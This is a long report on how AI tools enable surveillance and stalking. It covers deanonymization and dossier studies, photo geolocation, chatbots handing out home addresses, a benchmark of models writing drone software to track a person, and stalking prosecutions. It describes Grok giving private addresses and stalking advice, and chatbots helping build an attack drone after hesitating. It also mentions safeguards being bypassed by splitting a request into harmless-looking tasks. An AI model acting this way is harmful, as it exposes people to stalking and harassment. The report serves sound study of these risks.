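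### Controls at the source

The FAA runs two programmes for owners who don't want the public to follow their planes. Under the first, Limiting Aircraft Data Displayed, tracking companies that accept the FAA's flight data must agree to hide the planes of owners who ask. The second gives a plane a temporary code that the public registry does not connect to its owner. The FAA still knows whose plane it is, so the pilot keeps normal air traffic services, unlike with the anonymous mode for small aircraft.

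Both leave the plane broadcasting its position. According to GIJN, an amateur receiving station costs between $10 and $200, and a network of volunteers who own such stations isn't bound by any agreement with the FAA. Sweeney's accounts relied on a network like this. When Musk's jet began to use a temporary code, Sweeney said it complicated the tracking but did not stop it. A well-known jet is hard to disguise, and its registration number stays painted on it even when its code changes.

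Companies as well as celebrities use the display programme. CNN reported in 2025 that airlines flying deportees had used it to keep their planes off popular tracking sites. An owner doesn't have to show that anyone is in danger, so the rule treats a frightened singer and a government contractor alike. Volunteer receivers make both owners' planes trackable anyway, and it is difficult to see how they could do this for only one of them.

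A 2024 law strengthened these protections and added one for owners' names. The first part of *49 U.S.C. § 44114* requires the FAA to withhold a private aircraft's registration number from broad display if the owner asks, but this doesn't apply to the markings on the plane itself. The second part covers details such as the owner's name and address, and the FAA had until May 16, 2026 to set up a procedure for withholding them.

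Owners have been able to make these requests since March 28, 2025, when the FAA (2025) opened an online form. The owner must sign the request personally, according to the FAA's *Request to Withhold Aircraft Ownership Data*, last updated in August 2026. Government planes and those that carry the public for hire don't qualify. In *FAA Implements Section 803's Data Privacy Provisions*, the law firm Husch Blackwell asked early on whether companies could use the process as well as individuals. This matters a lot because companies own so many of the jets, but the FAA's criteria depend on how the plane is used and don't mention companies.

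An opt-in rule mostly helps aircraft owners who know about it. Ryan (2026) reports in *Pilot Groups Press FAA On Aircraft Registry Data* that the FAA asked for comments in April 2025 on removing owners' details from its public searches and reports, and that in August 2026 it was still considering whether to withhold some of those details without individual requests. Four aviation groups want the FAA to disclose only what the registry needs to function.

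Their best argument is that owners must give the government their names and addresses to register a plane, so the government should be slow to share that information for any other purpose. The letter also warns of harassment and identity theft, but cites no owner who has suffered either.

The groups are concerned about billing as well as stalking. *California Pilots Challenge Use of ADS-B Data for Aircraft Taxes* (Walsh, 2026) reports that Los Angeles County uses ADS-B data to find aircraft that owe property tax. In a statement that Ryan quotes, Jim Coon of the Aircraft Owners and Pilots Association, one of the four groups, said that open access to owners' details for almost any purpose, including collecting airport fees, "just crosses the line". A bill in Congress, the ALERT Act, would restrict the use of ADS-B data to identify aircraft for billing unless the owner or operator consents.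 *Consumer Group Targets ADS-B Billing Restriction in ALERT Act* (Ryan, 2026) describes a consumer group's opposition to the restriction. Owners can sincerely fear being followed and also want to avoid these charges, but restricting billing would not stop anyone from following them.

Closing the registry also has drawbacks. Buyers and lenders use it to check who owns a plane and who has a claim on it. The NBAA (2025), which represents business aviation and signed the 2026 letter, set up a task force to improve security without cutting off that access. Reporters would lose the link from an aircraft to its owner whenever the owner wanted it hidden.

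The registry is the part of plane tracking that the government can control, because it decides whether to publish the name that goes with a plane's signal. Withholding names will do little for Musk, because thousands of people can already identify his jet from copies of old lists. A weekend pilot with a Cessna could benefit a good deal, provided that nobody has already linked the plane to its owner and the pilot knows to ask for the name to be withheld.

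## Tools that profile people from posts and photos

People often post under made-up names and share photographs without saying where they took them. Identifying or locating them used to take a trained analyst. By early 2025, web services were offering to do this for the public.

### YouTube-Tools and GeoSpy

404 Media's *Developer Builds Tool That Scrapes YouTube Comments* describes YouTube-Tools, one of a group of services that grew out of a site for investigating usernames in the video game League of Legends. In May 2025 the service claimed that it might be able to find every comment a person had ever left on YouTube. It used a modified language model from the French company Mistral to write a background report with guesses about the commenter's location, languages and politics. The developer said the service was for police, but anyone with a credit card and an email address could sign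 up for about $20 a month.

YouTube mostly groups comments by video, but this service grouped them by person, so ten years of someone's passing remarks about bus strikes and school holidays could be enough to guess their town. The card payment left a record of who had paid, which might help the police after a crime, but it was no check on what a customer intended.

GeoSpy estimates where a photo was taken, using clues such as vegetation, architecture and the distance between buildings. Graylark Technologies, a Boston company, trained it on millions of images. Members of the public used it for months, and some asked for help stalking specific women, according to 404 Media's *The Powerful AI Tool That Cops (or Stalkers) Can Use*. The founder pushed back against these requests, and the company closed public access after 404 Media contacted it. By then Graylark was marketing the tool to police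 and government agencies.

GeoSpy works out where a photo was taken by analyzing the image, so it doesn't need the GPS coordinates that phones attach to pictures and social networks usually strip. According to Malwarebytes' *AI tool GeoSpy analyzes images and identifies locations in seconds* (2025), when GeoSpy can't find the street, it may still narrow the search to a few square miles. In a city, an area that size holds tens of thousands of people, but a former partner who knows what car to look for could drive around it in an evening.

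The people who asked for help finding women made their purpose obvious. Someone who only uploaded a photograph of a woman on a balcony would not have revealed their purpose to the company, so the requests that came to light probably came from the least careful users.

### What language models changed

Researchers knew how to identify anonymous people from their data long before language models. In 2008, Arvind Narayanan and Vitaly Shmatikov matched anonymous Netflix ratings to public profiles on the film site IMDb. An ordinary program could compare the two because both were already tables of titles and scores. Forum comments lack that structure. A remark such as "third night shift in a row and the trams are off again" suggests a job and a kind of city, but until recently only a person could make those inferences.

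A language model can turn thousands of such remarks into a list of likely facts. *Automated Profile Inference with Language Model Agents* (2025) used four cooperating agents to do this, and they inferred 85–92% of personal attributes correctly, according to one later source. Knowing that an account belongs to a nurse in Leeds does not identify the nurse. Working out who is behind the account is a second step, called deanonymization.

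Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) argue in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* that models pick up the same clues a skilled investigator would, but much more cheaply. The saving matters most to somebody with many targets, such as a government that wants to identify every critic on a forum. A stalker with one target may be willing to spend weeks on the search, so the bigger change for them is that it no longer takes an investigator's skill.

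### Naming anonymous writers

Lermen and colleagues started with 338 Hacker News users who had linked their LinkedIn profiles. They had a model summarise each user's posts and remove names, links and other direct identifiers. An AI agent with web search then tried to work out who each person was. It named 226 correctly and 25 wrongly, and gave no name for nearly all the rest. It therefore correctly identified 67% of the users (its recall), and 90% of its guesses were right (its precision). Each attempt cost between $1 and $4.

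These users had chosen to reveal their identities, so they had probably been less careful than people with something to hide. A harder test used interviews with scientists that Anthropic had published with identifying details partly removed. The agent named nine of the 33 scientists correctly, as far as the researchers could tell, and got two wrong. The model refused or gave no answer for the other 22.

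The team also tried the reverse task of starting from a known person and finding their anonymous account, which is closer to what a stalker might want. The program summarised each profile, made a shortlist of similar accounts and had a model compare the details. It searched for 987 people among about 89,000 Hacker News accounts. When set so that 99% of its guesses would be right, it found 45.1% of them, compared with 0.1% for an adaptation of the Netflix method.

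The result was much weaker for film discussions on Reddit. The researchers split each user's comments between a large film forum and several smaller ones, then tried to match the halves. At 90% precision, they matched 3.1% of users who had mentioned a single film in both places and 48.1% of those who had mentioned ten or more. Because the risk builds up across posts, a user would have trouble noticing when they had posted enough to be matched.

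### Phone records and dossiers

Location records from data brokers usually carry a device identifier instead of a name. In *Agentic AI-Powered Re-Identification*, Thees, Müller and Templ (2026) tested how much protection this gives. They recruited 43 volunteers in Switzerland and simulated three weeks of phone locations around each person's real home and workplace. Agents running on Claude Sonnet 4.6 then searched public sources for someone who matched both places.

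The agents produced 19 names, 18 of them correct, at an average of $2.24 and 17 minutes per person. By the researchers' own check, only 25 of the 43 people could be identified. People in large apartment blocks were safer, because an address there fits many households and the program was designed to stop when the evidence was weak. With only 19 names, the true error rate could be from under 1% to about 25%.

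Once a buyer knows whose phone produced a location trace, they can connect everything in it to that person, including each clinic visit and where the person spent every Friday evening.

In *AI Agents Enable Mass Profiling*, published in December 2026, Paleka, Lermen and colleagues built an agent that takes a person's name and writes a dossier on them. About 140 volunteers agreed to let it investigate them, and 89 read their dossiers and answered questions about them. The average dossier was 12,800 words long and cost about $100, according to a Russian report on the study (Antipov, 2026, *Интернет помнит всё, а ИИ знает, где искать. Эпоха цифровой анонимности заканчивается*). Volunteers rated the dossiers' accuracy 8.2 out of 10 on average and estimated that a person would need about 30 hours to do the same work.

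One dossier gave the dates of two overlapping relationships, which the volunteer said revealed "infidelity I thought was well hidden." Another contained a home address that the volunteer believed was nowhere on the internet. The agent had worked it out from the family's email domain, which abbreviated the street name and house number. A third linked a woman to her father, although neither had mentioned the connection publicly.

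The researchers also hired three private detectives, at an average of $72 an hour, to answer 88 questions about seven of the volunteers. The detectives answered 55% correctly, taking about four hours and costing $284 per case. The agent matched this for $16 and reached 78% for $70. The detectives could use paid databases and AI tools, but they couldn't interview anyone or visit a house, which is a large part of what clients pay detectives to do. The comparison therefore covers only quick online research, and its sample of seven volunteers is small.

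The agent also used sources that most people would not call public, including commercial databases and services that search old data leaks. Anyone can pay to query these, but the people in them never chose to publish that information.

One volunteer tried to mislead the agent by planting false facts, including an invented girlfriend thanked in a research paper. According to 凤凰网's *AI 已经能开盒所有人* (2026), a Chinese report, the dossier noted the target's deliberate light obfuscation, and checking the girlfriend added only 5% to the agent's costs. This single attempt suggests that a few casual lies won't be enough, but it can't show that decoys never work.

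Apps can build similar profiles from material that people never post. Bot Mutiny's *Harvard Study Reveals AI Smartphone Privacy Leakage* (2026) describes an experiment in which 465 people gave an app access to some of their photos, calendars, contacts and locations. A language model was sometimes wrong but could often infer sensitive facts about the participants and about their friends, who had not consented.

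### Locating photographs

AI is less reliable at working out where a photo was taken than at searching for a name. In *Evaluating Precise Geolocation Inference Capabilities of Vision Language Models* (2025), Jay, Nguyen and colleagues tested general-purpose models on single Google Street View images. Many had a median error of under 300 kilometres, and giving them extra tools cut the error by up to 30.6%. Those models are now very old. *Evaluation of Geolocation Capabilities of Multimodal Large Language Models* (2025) cites a test in which OpenAI's o3 located privacy-sensitive photos far more accurately than untrained people.

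*GeoSearch* (2026) compares specialised systems on a standard set of about 3,000 internet photos. PlaNet, an early system, placed 8.5% of them within a kilometre, and the more recent GeoR-R placed 18.1%. Even these figures may overstate how well some systems locate photos. *Where or Who?* (2026) warns of "photographer leakage", where a system does well partly by recognising whose photo it is, which can change which system scores highest. The same set appears in 42 of the 92 papers that *Where or Who?* reviewed, so a flaw in the set would affect much of the field.

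An 18% success rate can still expose people who post many photos. If each of ten photos had an independent 18% chance, the system would have an 86% chance of placing at least one within a kilometre. The real chance would be lower because photos taken from the same window share the same clues, and the user would still have to work out which guess was right. But someone who already knows the target's town can rule out most of the wrong guesses.

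How accurate a location guess must be to be useful also depends on what the searcher already knows. *VeilLens* (2026), which tests ways of altering photos to protect privacy, counts any guess within ten kilometres as a failure of protection. An ex-husband who already knows what town his former wife lives in would learn nothing from such a guess, but if she has moved across the country to get away from him, it could give him the only information he is missing.

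*Pinpoint* (2026) locates photos by comparing them with a large collection of images. It gets strong results without using a language model, so restrictions on chatbots would not stop this kind of search. The paper lists disaster response and open-source investigation among the benefits, and stalking and doxxing (publishing someone's private details, such as their address) among the risks.

A face in a photo can be more useful than the background. In September 2026, Clearview, which sells facial recognition to police, was testing a tool that uses a face match to find a person's possible addresses, employers, associates and social media accounts, Lacsina reports in *This AI can search the web and piece together your life*.

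### Home addresses from chatbots

Sometimes a chatbot can provide a person's address from a name alone. In December 2025 the technology site Futurism asked Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, about 33 people who were not public figures, using prompts as simple as a name followed by "address". Grok returned correct, current home addresses for at least ten of them and work addresses for four others. Grok has also given advice on stalking, which is a separate failure.

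For *Dear Chatbots*, an analysis for the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a US nonprofit, Sherman (2026) asked four other chatbots, "can you provide me with someone's home address?" Gemini, ChatGPT, Claude and Meta AI all refused. This test is easier than Futurism's because the question names nobody, so no chatbot could have answered it. A fair comparison would give all five chatbots the same list of names.

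Sherman then asked Gemini and ChatGPT where else to look. Gemini named several people-search sites. ChatGPT described types of sources and warned against harassment, but listed ten companies when Sherman asked for names. Because of the refusal, a determined user would have to ask one or two more questions. *ChatGPT as a Surveillance Assistant?* (2026) tested ChatGPT on a much wider range of surveillance requests.

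Grok attributed some of the addresses to a data broker. People-search brokers copy public records, link them to named individuals and sell the result for a few dollars or less, usually without seriously vetting the buyer. Sherman points out that the same records were much harder to use when they were kept in county filing cabinets, because a stranger had to know roughly where the person lived, go there and ask for them. A broker's customer needs only the person's name and perhaps an approximate age.

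Sherman puts most of the blame on the brokers, which is fair, since the addresses would be for sale even if every chatbot refused to provide them. But a chatbot that does provide them removes the little effort still needed to find them, and does so for free. The most direct remedy is to have the record removed from the broker's site, as Californians can now request in bulk, because chatbots, search engines and paying customers then all lose access to it.

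Refusals are easier to design for address lookups than for deanonymization, because a request for a named person's address is easy to recognise. Lermen and colleagues are pessimistic about blocking their method because its steps look like ordinary summarising, searching and ranking. An earlier attack on the same scientists' interviews got past a model's safeguards by splitting the job into harmless-looking tasks.

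### False matches

Almost 97% of the volunteers who read their dossiers found at least one mistake. A detailed check of 20 dossiers found that about 3% of the claims were false. At that rate, a dossier with 400 claims would contain about 12 false ones. A reader can't tell which they are, and the hundreds of correct details around the false ones make them more convincing.

Some of the errors were funny, such as when the agent mistook a family cat's Facebook page for that of a volunteer's sister. Another dossier included a false claim that a volunteer had exaggerated their achievements, which the volunteer said could end a career. Volunteers judged that 13% of the false statements they assessed could do serious harm. They were able to read their dossiers and object, but someone profiled in secret would not know there was anything to correct.

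Searching for many people at once makes the problem worse. In most of their tests, Lermen and colleagues made sure that every account had a match. They estimate that if only one account in 10,000 had a match, their method could still find 9% of those matches at 90% precision. In a million accounts, 100 would have a match. The method would find nine of them, and to keep 90% precision it could wrongly name only one person among the other 999,900.

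The researchers checked this with 5,000 accounts that had no match. That is far too few to measure such a low error rate, and they acknowledge that the estimates vary a lot in this range. If the method named the wrong person once in every 10,000 tries, the test would probably have missed it. At that rate, the search would produce about 100 false names along with the nine correct ones, and a police force that treated all 109 as suspects would be wrong about more than nine in ten.

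False matches have begun to reach the courts. Techdirt reported in July 2026 on a Munich case in which Google's AI summaries confused two publishers with other companies and linked them to scams. The court issued a temporary injunction and treated the summaries as Google's own statements, because the links beneath them did not support the claims. The publishers could sue because they saw what Google had said about them, but someone wrongly identified by a stalker would have no such warning.

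### What data-protection and scraping law covers

Courts in Europe and the United States have accepted that collecting public facts can invade privacy. In 2014 the EU's Court of Justice ordered Google to remove a link to a 1998 newspaper notice about a man's debts from the results of searches for his name. American courts have treated the long-term collection of a person's movements as a search under the Fourth Amendment, but the amendment restrains the government, not private individuals.

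The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, has no general exception for public information. A company that collects strangers' comments needs a legal basis and must normally tell them it is doing so. Political opinions get extra protection unless the person has clearly made them public. That exception would be little help to a service like YouTube-Tools, because a commenter who never stated a political view has not made public the one a model infers.

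Truly anonymous data falls outside the GDPR, but data counts as personal if someone is reasonably likely to be able to identify the person, given the cost and time required. Thees and colleagues argue that agents make identification more likely. If an agent can identify the person behind a location trace in 17 minutes for $2.24, a broker will find it hard to call the trace anonymous.

The GDPR also exempts individuals acting for purely personal or household purposes, so nobody needs a legal basis to keep a friend's address. The Court of Justice has read this exemption narrowly, though a stalker might still try to rely on it. František Ryneš, a Czech man whose house had been attacked, put up a camera that also filmed the street and the house opposite. The court ruled in 2014 that the exemption did not cover the camera. By the same reasoning, a program that records a neighbour's front door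 probably isn't exempt either. A dossier that someone compiles from web pages and never shows to anyone is a harder case. Either way, the exemption does not cover a company that sells the means of making one.

The rules are hard to enforce against companies abroad. The Dutch regulator fined Clearview €30.5 million in 2024 over its database of face photos scraped from the internet. Clearview, which has no office in the EU, called the decision unenforceable.

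The United States has no general federal privacy law, so disputes about scraping mostly concern hacking law and contracts. In 2022 a federal appeals court found that copying LinkedIn profiles that anyone can view without logging in probably doesn't break the federal anti-hacking law. hiQ, the company that copied them, still lost on contract grounds because it had agreed to LinkedIn's terms. YouTube's *Developer Policies* set conditions for services that use its official data channels, and YouTube's terms of service forbid most other automated copying. These rules let YouTube bring a claim against a scraper but give very little legal recourse to people whose comments are copied.

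Most of this law regulates companies that collect or sell the data. When someone has a coding agent write a private scraper, there may be no such company, and a data-protection regulator would have no easy way to learn that the program exists. Stalking law still applies to the person who uses the scraper, but usually only after the victim notices something and goes to the police.

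## Drone software that finds and follows a person

YouTube-Tools and GeoSpy needed comments and photos that were already online. A drone with a camera takes its own pictures, so it can follow someone who has never posted anything and has had every data broker delete their records.

Cheap drones already fly well, but they need extra software to find a particular person inside a building. In summer 2026, Anthropic and Andon Labs, a San Francisco start-up that tests AI models, published a test of whether AI models could write that software.

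### The five sub-tasks

In Anthropic's *Project Pilot*, a model has to make a small four-rotor drone find a person in an office from a reference photo of their face and then follow them. An earlier project had a robot dog fetch a beach ball, a task Anthropic admits was neither very practical nor very worrying. The company chose a surveillance task this time because its uses and potential for abuse are both obvious.

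In Drone-Bench, a benchmark from Andon Labs, the model writes programs that fly the drone. Andon Labs announced the benchmark in *should we be worried about how good ai is getting at coding* and explained there why models don't give commands such as "go forward 3m" one at a time. When they did, the drone was far too slow to follow anyone, and the models were very bad at flying it this way.

Newer models still have the speed problem. Williams (2026), in *OpenAI’s Astra model is shockingly good at robotics*, reports that GPT-6 Astra briefly topped a ranking of robot-control models, ahead of specialised ones, but has to pause for seconds at a time to compute its next movement. A finished tracking program avoids these pauses because it runs without the model. It also doesn't need to contact the AI company, so the company might notice somebody writing the program but would have no record of the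 flights.

Andon Labs split the job into five sub-tasks. Reconstruct turns videos of the office into a 3D model and then a flat map of obstacles. Localize works out where the drone is on the map by comparing its current view with pictures taken from known positions. Navigate plans a route to another room and flies it, checking the position all the way because the drone doesn't move exactly as commanded. Once the drone is in the right room, Detect looks for the person in the video and draws a box around them. Follow then steers the drone to keep the box in the middle of the picture and the person at a steady distance.

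Engineers had solved all of these problems before. Live Science's *AI drone that could hunt and kill people built in just hours* describes two engineers who, in 2024, made a drone that found people and flew at them at full speed. It could recognise faces from up to ten metres. Burke (2025), in *Robot builds a robot's brain*, had an AI model write every line of a drone control station and then flew a real drone with it, though that software planned routes and didn't look for people. Drone-Bench tests whether a model working alone can choose suitable methods, adapt them to one drone in one building and get them to work together.

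### What counts as a pass

Andon's staff first wrote their own program for each sub-task with the help of coding agents, and the scores of those programs became the baseline. Joined together, the programs completed the whole mission on a real drone. Anthropic describes the staff as AI experts who are not full-time roboticists.

A pass therefore means a model did at least as well as a capable small team with good tools. Specialists can do much more. TechSpot's *Watch this autonomous drone chase a person through a forest without GPS* (2026) describes a Purdue University laboratory's drone that weaves between trees to keep up with someone, which is much harder than flying slowly around an office.

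Andon rebuilt the sub-tasks in software so that it could run each model many times without crashing anything. It ran all the tests itself, and Anthropic had no access to the benchmark, which is reassuring because one of Anthropic's own models came top. (*DroneBench*, a separate benchmark with almost the same name, has four tasks on building a drone control system, and its results shouldn't be mixed up with these.)

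### Results for the first 15 models

The 15 models came from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and ranged from GPT-4o (2024) to Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Newer models got further on every sub-task. They were best at detecting and following a person, and worst at reconstructing the office and working out where the drone was.

Claude Fable 5 did best overall. It scored above the baseline, Andon's own program, on every sub-task except reconstruction, where its best score was about 47% of the baseline score. This doesn't mean that the model got 47% of the map right.

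Andon then tried Fable 5's programs on the real drone. They detected and followed a person noticeably better than the baseline programs did, but they couldn't get the drone from one room to another because the steps for doing so relied on a faulty map. In one video, the drone flies into a wall that the software had mistaken for a doorway.

Fable 5 also checked some of its own work. It estimated the tilt of the drone's camera to within four degrees from the grout lines on the floor, which appear to converge in the distance. In another run, it built a rough copy of the test environment to catch bugs before submitting its program. When Bilawal Sidhu built WorldView, he had to spot the faults himself and send the agents screenshots. A user who knows nothing about drones gains much more from an agent that can find some of its own mistakes.

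### Why the best runs were six months ahead

Andon ran each test ten times. On four of the five sub-tasks, at least one run reached the baseline, but Fable 5's average run reached it on only three. According to Anthropic, models' average performance trails their best by about six months, so Fable 5 typically did about as well as the best single runs at the start of 2026.

The best of ten attempts will beat the average whenever the attempts vary, and these probably varied a good deal, because one wrong guess about the camera or the scale of the room can ruin an otherwise sound program. If a model reaches the baseline in one run out of five, ten runs will include at least one success about 89% of the time. Later models make fewer of these mistakes, and eventually a typical run is as good as an earlier model's best run. That took six months here, but the time could easily be different for another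 task.

Whether the best run or the average run matters more depends on who is using the model. A program only has to be written well once, because its owner can then keep and copy it, so the best run matters more than it would for medical advice, where every answer has to be right. But the owner has to know which of the ten programs is the good one. Andon had a simulator to score them. A beginner at home would have to fly each one and see whether it hit anything, so the average run is a better guide to what a beginner would get.

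A whole flight is also harder to make reliable than a single step. If each of the five steps worked nine times in ten, and their failures were independent, the full mission would succeed about six times in ten.

### Later models

Anthropic expected that once a model could reconstruct the office, the full mission would suddenly become feasible. A model did so very soon afterwards. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 2026. By September 21, Bloj (2026) had reported in *Le dernier modèle d’OpenAI peut opérer un drone pour «surveiller» des individus* that it was the first model to pass the benchmark, beating the human-and-AI baseline on all five sub-tasks.

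Results on a related test make this jump less surprising. In Andon Labs' *Blueprint-Bench 2*, agents draw a floor plan of an apartment from about 20 photos. Several newer models, including GPT-6 Astra, rank above Fable 5, and Gemini 4 Carbon matches the human score of 0.586 out of 1. A floor plan is less detailed than a map a drone can use to fly safely, but both require working out the shape of a building from pictures.

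So Fable 5's collision with the wall no longer shows what models can't do. The test is still limited, because Andon used one office floor plan, slow flight and few people, and never tried a crowd outdoors. Passing five simulated sub-tasks is also not the same as completing the mission on a real drone, where Fable 5 had trouble with doorways.

Crowds may be the most serious of these gaps, because false matches increase with the number of faces, just as they do in searches for anonymous accounts. A detector that wrongly matched one stranger in a thousand would produce about five false matches in a railway station with 5,000 people. Someone can check the name on a dossier before acting on it, but a drone that has locked on to the wrong person is already following them before anyone checks the match.

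### The NBC News report

In August 2026, NBC News reported on a drone costing roughly $100. OODA Loop's *AI wrote the code to make a $100 drone stalk a person* includes the opening of that report, in which the drone uses facial recognition to pursue its target around a house, through doorways and past lamps. Programs built with models from Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies direct the drone.

The summary attributes the finding to "a new evaluation", so NBC's reporters did not build the drone. Given the timing and the task, the evaluation is almost certainly Drone-Bench, although the summary doesn't name it and mentions a house, whereas Project Pilot describes an office. If it is, a drone that glides through doorways was probably running the baseline programs, since Fable 5's drone couldn't change rooms. "AI wrote the code" would be a fair headline for both the baseline and Fable 5's program,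 but AI experts guided the writing of the baseline. The film would then show what experts can do with coding agents, and very little about what a beginner could do.

OODA Loop mentions no model that objected to the work. Stories of chatbots objecting may come from a different project by a journalist. *AI helped me (almost) build a killer drone*, in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, describes reporter Matt Smith's attempt that summer to make an attack drone from parts. The chatbots hesitated and one refused at one point, but all helped in the end.

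Smith's drone followed its route across the map correctly, but it did not account for altitude and crashed while returning at full speed. The software was written quickly, while the frame, motors and wiring took months and several hired experts. Andon's team avoided nearly all of the hardware work by using a shop-bought drone. This is one reason its results are more worrying than Smith's in the ordinary case, where one person wants to watch another.

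### Rescue, policing and stalking

Anthropic lists search and rescue, disaster response and lawful police work as legitimate uses. In *I gave Claude a $100 drone and some instructions*, Gorpynich (2026) imagines tiny drones that scan rubble and enter buildings after a hurricane, but concedes that the potential for misuse is huge.

The rescue argument is strong for the parts of the software that map and navigate a building, but weaker for the parts that recognise and follow a particular person. A team outside a collapsed block of flats would want a drone that can map the inside, keep track of its own position and find a way through. But rescuers want to find everyone under the rubble, whoever they are, and have little reason to follow someone from room to room once they have found them. Exceptions include searches for a lost child or a man with dementia who has wandered off, where the family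 has a photo and the person may keep moving.

Stalkers need the parts of this software that rescuers need least, and coding models learned to write those parts first. Most victims know their stalker, so the stalker can usually get a reference photo.

Cheap drones are bad at following anyone secretly, because they buzz loudly and their batteries run down in minutes. This limits covert tracking more than any weakness in the code does. But a stalker may want to be noticed, and a woman who sees the same drone outside her kitchen window three evenings in a row has good reason to be afraid. Software that flies the drone would also spare the stalker from learning to pilot it.

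Police forces have better drones and many more of them. Techdirt's *surveillance drones* reports that by February 2026 more than 1,000 American public safety agencies, including fire services, had federal waivers to automate drone flights and send drones as first responders. The FAA sped up the waiver process in April 2025 and issued more waivers in the next ten months than in the previous seven years.

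Sending a drone to a car crash is easy to defend, but the same drone could also follow a protester home. Staff costs are a modest check on that at present, because a force that needs one pilot for every drone can follow only as many people as it has pilots. Anthropic expects that once models reliably match human teams, organisations will start to see human oversight as a cost rather than a safeguard. It cites coding agents, whose users at first approved nearly every action but within months let the agents run alone for long stretches. The comparison seems apt, except that a coding agent's mistakes are usually easier to undo than a drone's.

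### Ability and willingness

Drone-Bench scores whether the programs work. The models must have written tracking software when researchers asked for it, since a model that always refused would have produced nothing to test. The scores don't show whether Fable 5 would do the same for a man who uploads a photo of his ex-wife and explains why he wants to find her. Anthropic doesn't mention whether any model objected during the tests.

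Refusals could also distort the scores. If a model declined in two runs out of ten and those runs counted as failures, its average would understate its skill. There is no sign that this happened, but a benchmark built to measure ability can't distinguish refusal from inability unless somebody counts the refusals.

It is also not obvious what a cautious model should refuse. Reconstruct, Localize and Navigate don't involve a person, and a company that makes warehouse robots needs all three. Only Detect, which includes a photo of a particular person's face, makes the overall purpose fairly clear. Measuring a model's willingness to help with surveillance takes a different kind of test, such as an audit that gave ChatGPT 110 surveillance requests.

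Publishing a surveillance benchmark carries some risk because it gives developers a goal to work toward. *Should we be worried about how good ai is getting at coding* responds that evaluations are "for sure dual use" but that it is better to know than to ignore the problem. That seems right here. Two engineers had already built a drone that chased people in 2024, so the benchmark revealed little that a determined person couldn't find, and it gave everyone else a record, with dates, of how quickly models were catching up.

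## Stalkers and abusive partners

Drone-Bench measured what AI models can build when researchers ask them to, but court records are better evidence of what stalkers do with AI. Five American prosecutions from 2025 and 2026 mostly concern fake pictures, impersonation and encouragement, and no coding assistant is known to have built a tracker in any of them.

### Five prosecutions

James Florence, a computer professional from Plymouth, Massachusetts, stalked more than a dozen women between 2008 and 2024, many of them friends or relatives. In the U.S. Department of Justice's *Agreed Upon Statement of Facts* (2025), he admits making at least three AI chatbots that posed as one of the women. He had given the chatbots her personal details, so a stranger who asked where she lived could get her real address and an invitation to come over. He also posted fake nude pictures and broke into victims'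 accounts.

Florence had been exposing his victims to strangers for years without AI. In 2012 he ran a fake Facebook account in another woman's name that listed her address and phone number. The chatbots were more convincing because they could answer each stranger's questions even when Florence was away from his computer.

The closest thing Florence had to a tracker was a ready-made alert from a website that gathers personal information, which notified him when the biographical details of two of the women changed. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Serial Cyberstalker Who Terrorized Women for 16 Years Sentenced to Nine Years* (2025), he had worked for ten years at MIT Lincoln Laboratory, a defence research centre. He could probably have written an alert program himself, but the website made that unnecessary. He was sentenced to nine years for seven counts of cyberstalking and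 one of possessing child sexual abuse images.

Brett Dadig, a would-be influencer from near Pittsburgh, harassed 11 women from five states, most of whom he met at gyms. He turned up at their homes and workplaces, posted their names and locations, and made threats on his podcast. Court Watch's *ChatGPT told a violent stalker to embrace the haters, indictment says* reports that he called ChatGPT his "therapist" and "best friend". By his account, it told him to keep podcasting because haters meant money and to keep messaging women, and it said he might meet his future wife at a gym.

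Much of this comes from Dadig's own podcast, and he is not a reliable witness. He called himself God's assassin, and his lawyer said he was severely mentally ill at the time, TribLive reported. Even if the account is accurate, the suggestion to look for a partner at a gym is ordinary dating advice. It was dangerous because of what Dadig was doing, and it is unclear how much of that he told the chatbot.

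The U.S. Department of Justice's *Whitehall Borough Resident Charged with Cyberstalking, Interstate Stalking and Threats* (2025) lists 14 counts against Dadig. He pleaded guilty to 11 of them in March 2026. In October a judge sentenced him to nearly four years in prison, according to WPXI's *Convicted cyberstalker sentenced to years in prison for harassing women online* (2026).

James Strahler received 15 years in prison in September 2026 for crimes that included threats of violence and both real and AI-generated sexual images. *First ‘Take It Down Act’ Sentencing Puts Man Behind Bars* (Cole, 2026) describes this as the first sentencing under the Take It Down Act, a 2025 US law against publishing intimate images without consent, including AI-generated ones. Prosecutors accused him of stalking former partners, according to WHIO's *Man accused of cyberstalking, creating AI-generated obscene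 material learns punishment* (2026). Joshua Stilman, from Michigan, pleaded guilty to cyberstalking with AI-generated pornography. According to the U.S. Department of Justice, his sentencing was set for May 21, 2026, and he faced up to five years in prison.

Darren Zhou, a former financial analyst in Florida, used ChatGPT to plan the murder of an ex-girlfriend. OpenAI reported him to the FBI, and he reached a plea deal on charges that included threats and cyberstalking, according to CNN Chile's *Condenan a hombre que planeó con ChatGPT el asesinato de su exnovia* (2026). He received eight years' probation (Lopez, *Young Man in Palm Beach Sentenced for Using ChatGPT*, 2026).

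Federal stalking law doesn't depend on whether the stalker used AI. Each ordinary count carries up to five years in prison, so Dadig's 11 counts carried up to 55. A stalker who breaks a protection order also faces at least 12 months for each charge involving the breach, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Whitehall Borough Resident Pleads Guilty to 11 Counts of Cyberstalking* (2026). Florence and Strahler also pleaded guilty to offences involving sexual images of children, so their long sentences are not evidence that courts punish the use of AI more severely.

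The same law could cover a custom tracker, because a program that checked a woman's accounts every hour would probably count as repeated conduct.

### What zero cases can show

The absence of trackers in five AI-related stalking prosecutions is weak evidence that stalkers don't build them. If one in five such prosecutions involved a tracker, a random sample of five would still contain none about a third of the time.

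These five aren't a random sample either. Florence's pictures and Dadig's podcast were meant for an audience, whereas a tracker works best if the victim never learns about it. A prosecutor who can prove that a man threatened a woman outside her home has little reason to explain which program he used to locate her.

Court cases also lag behind technology. Florence's crimes ended in September 2024 and Dadig's in November 2025, and coding agents have improved a lot since then. Although Dadig broadcast much of what he did, his case took almost a year from arrest to sentence. If someone built a tracker with an agent in the summer of 2026, the trial might well not happen until late 2027.

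So far, the documented harm from AI in stalking cases is mainly harassment. An AI company that focused only on tracking tools would miss nearly all of the harm in these five cases.

### Stalking advice from chatbots

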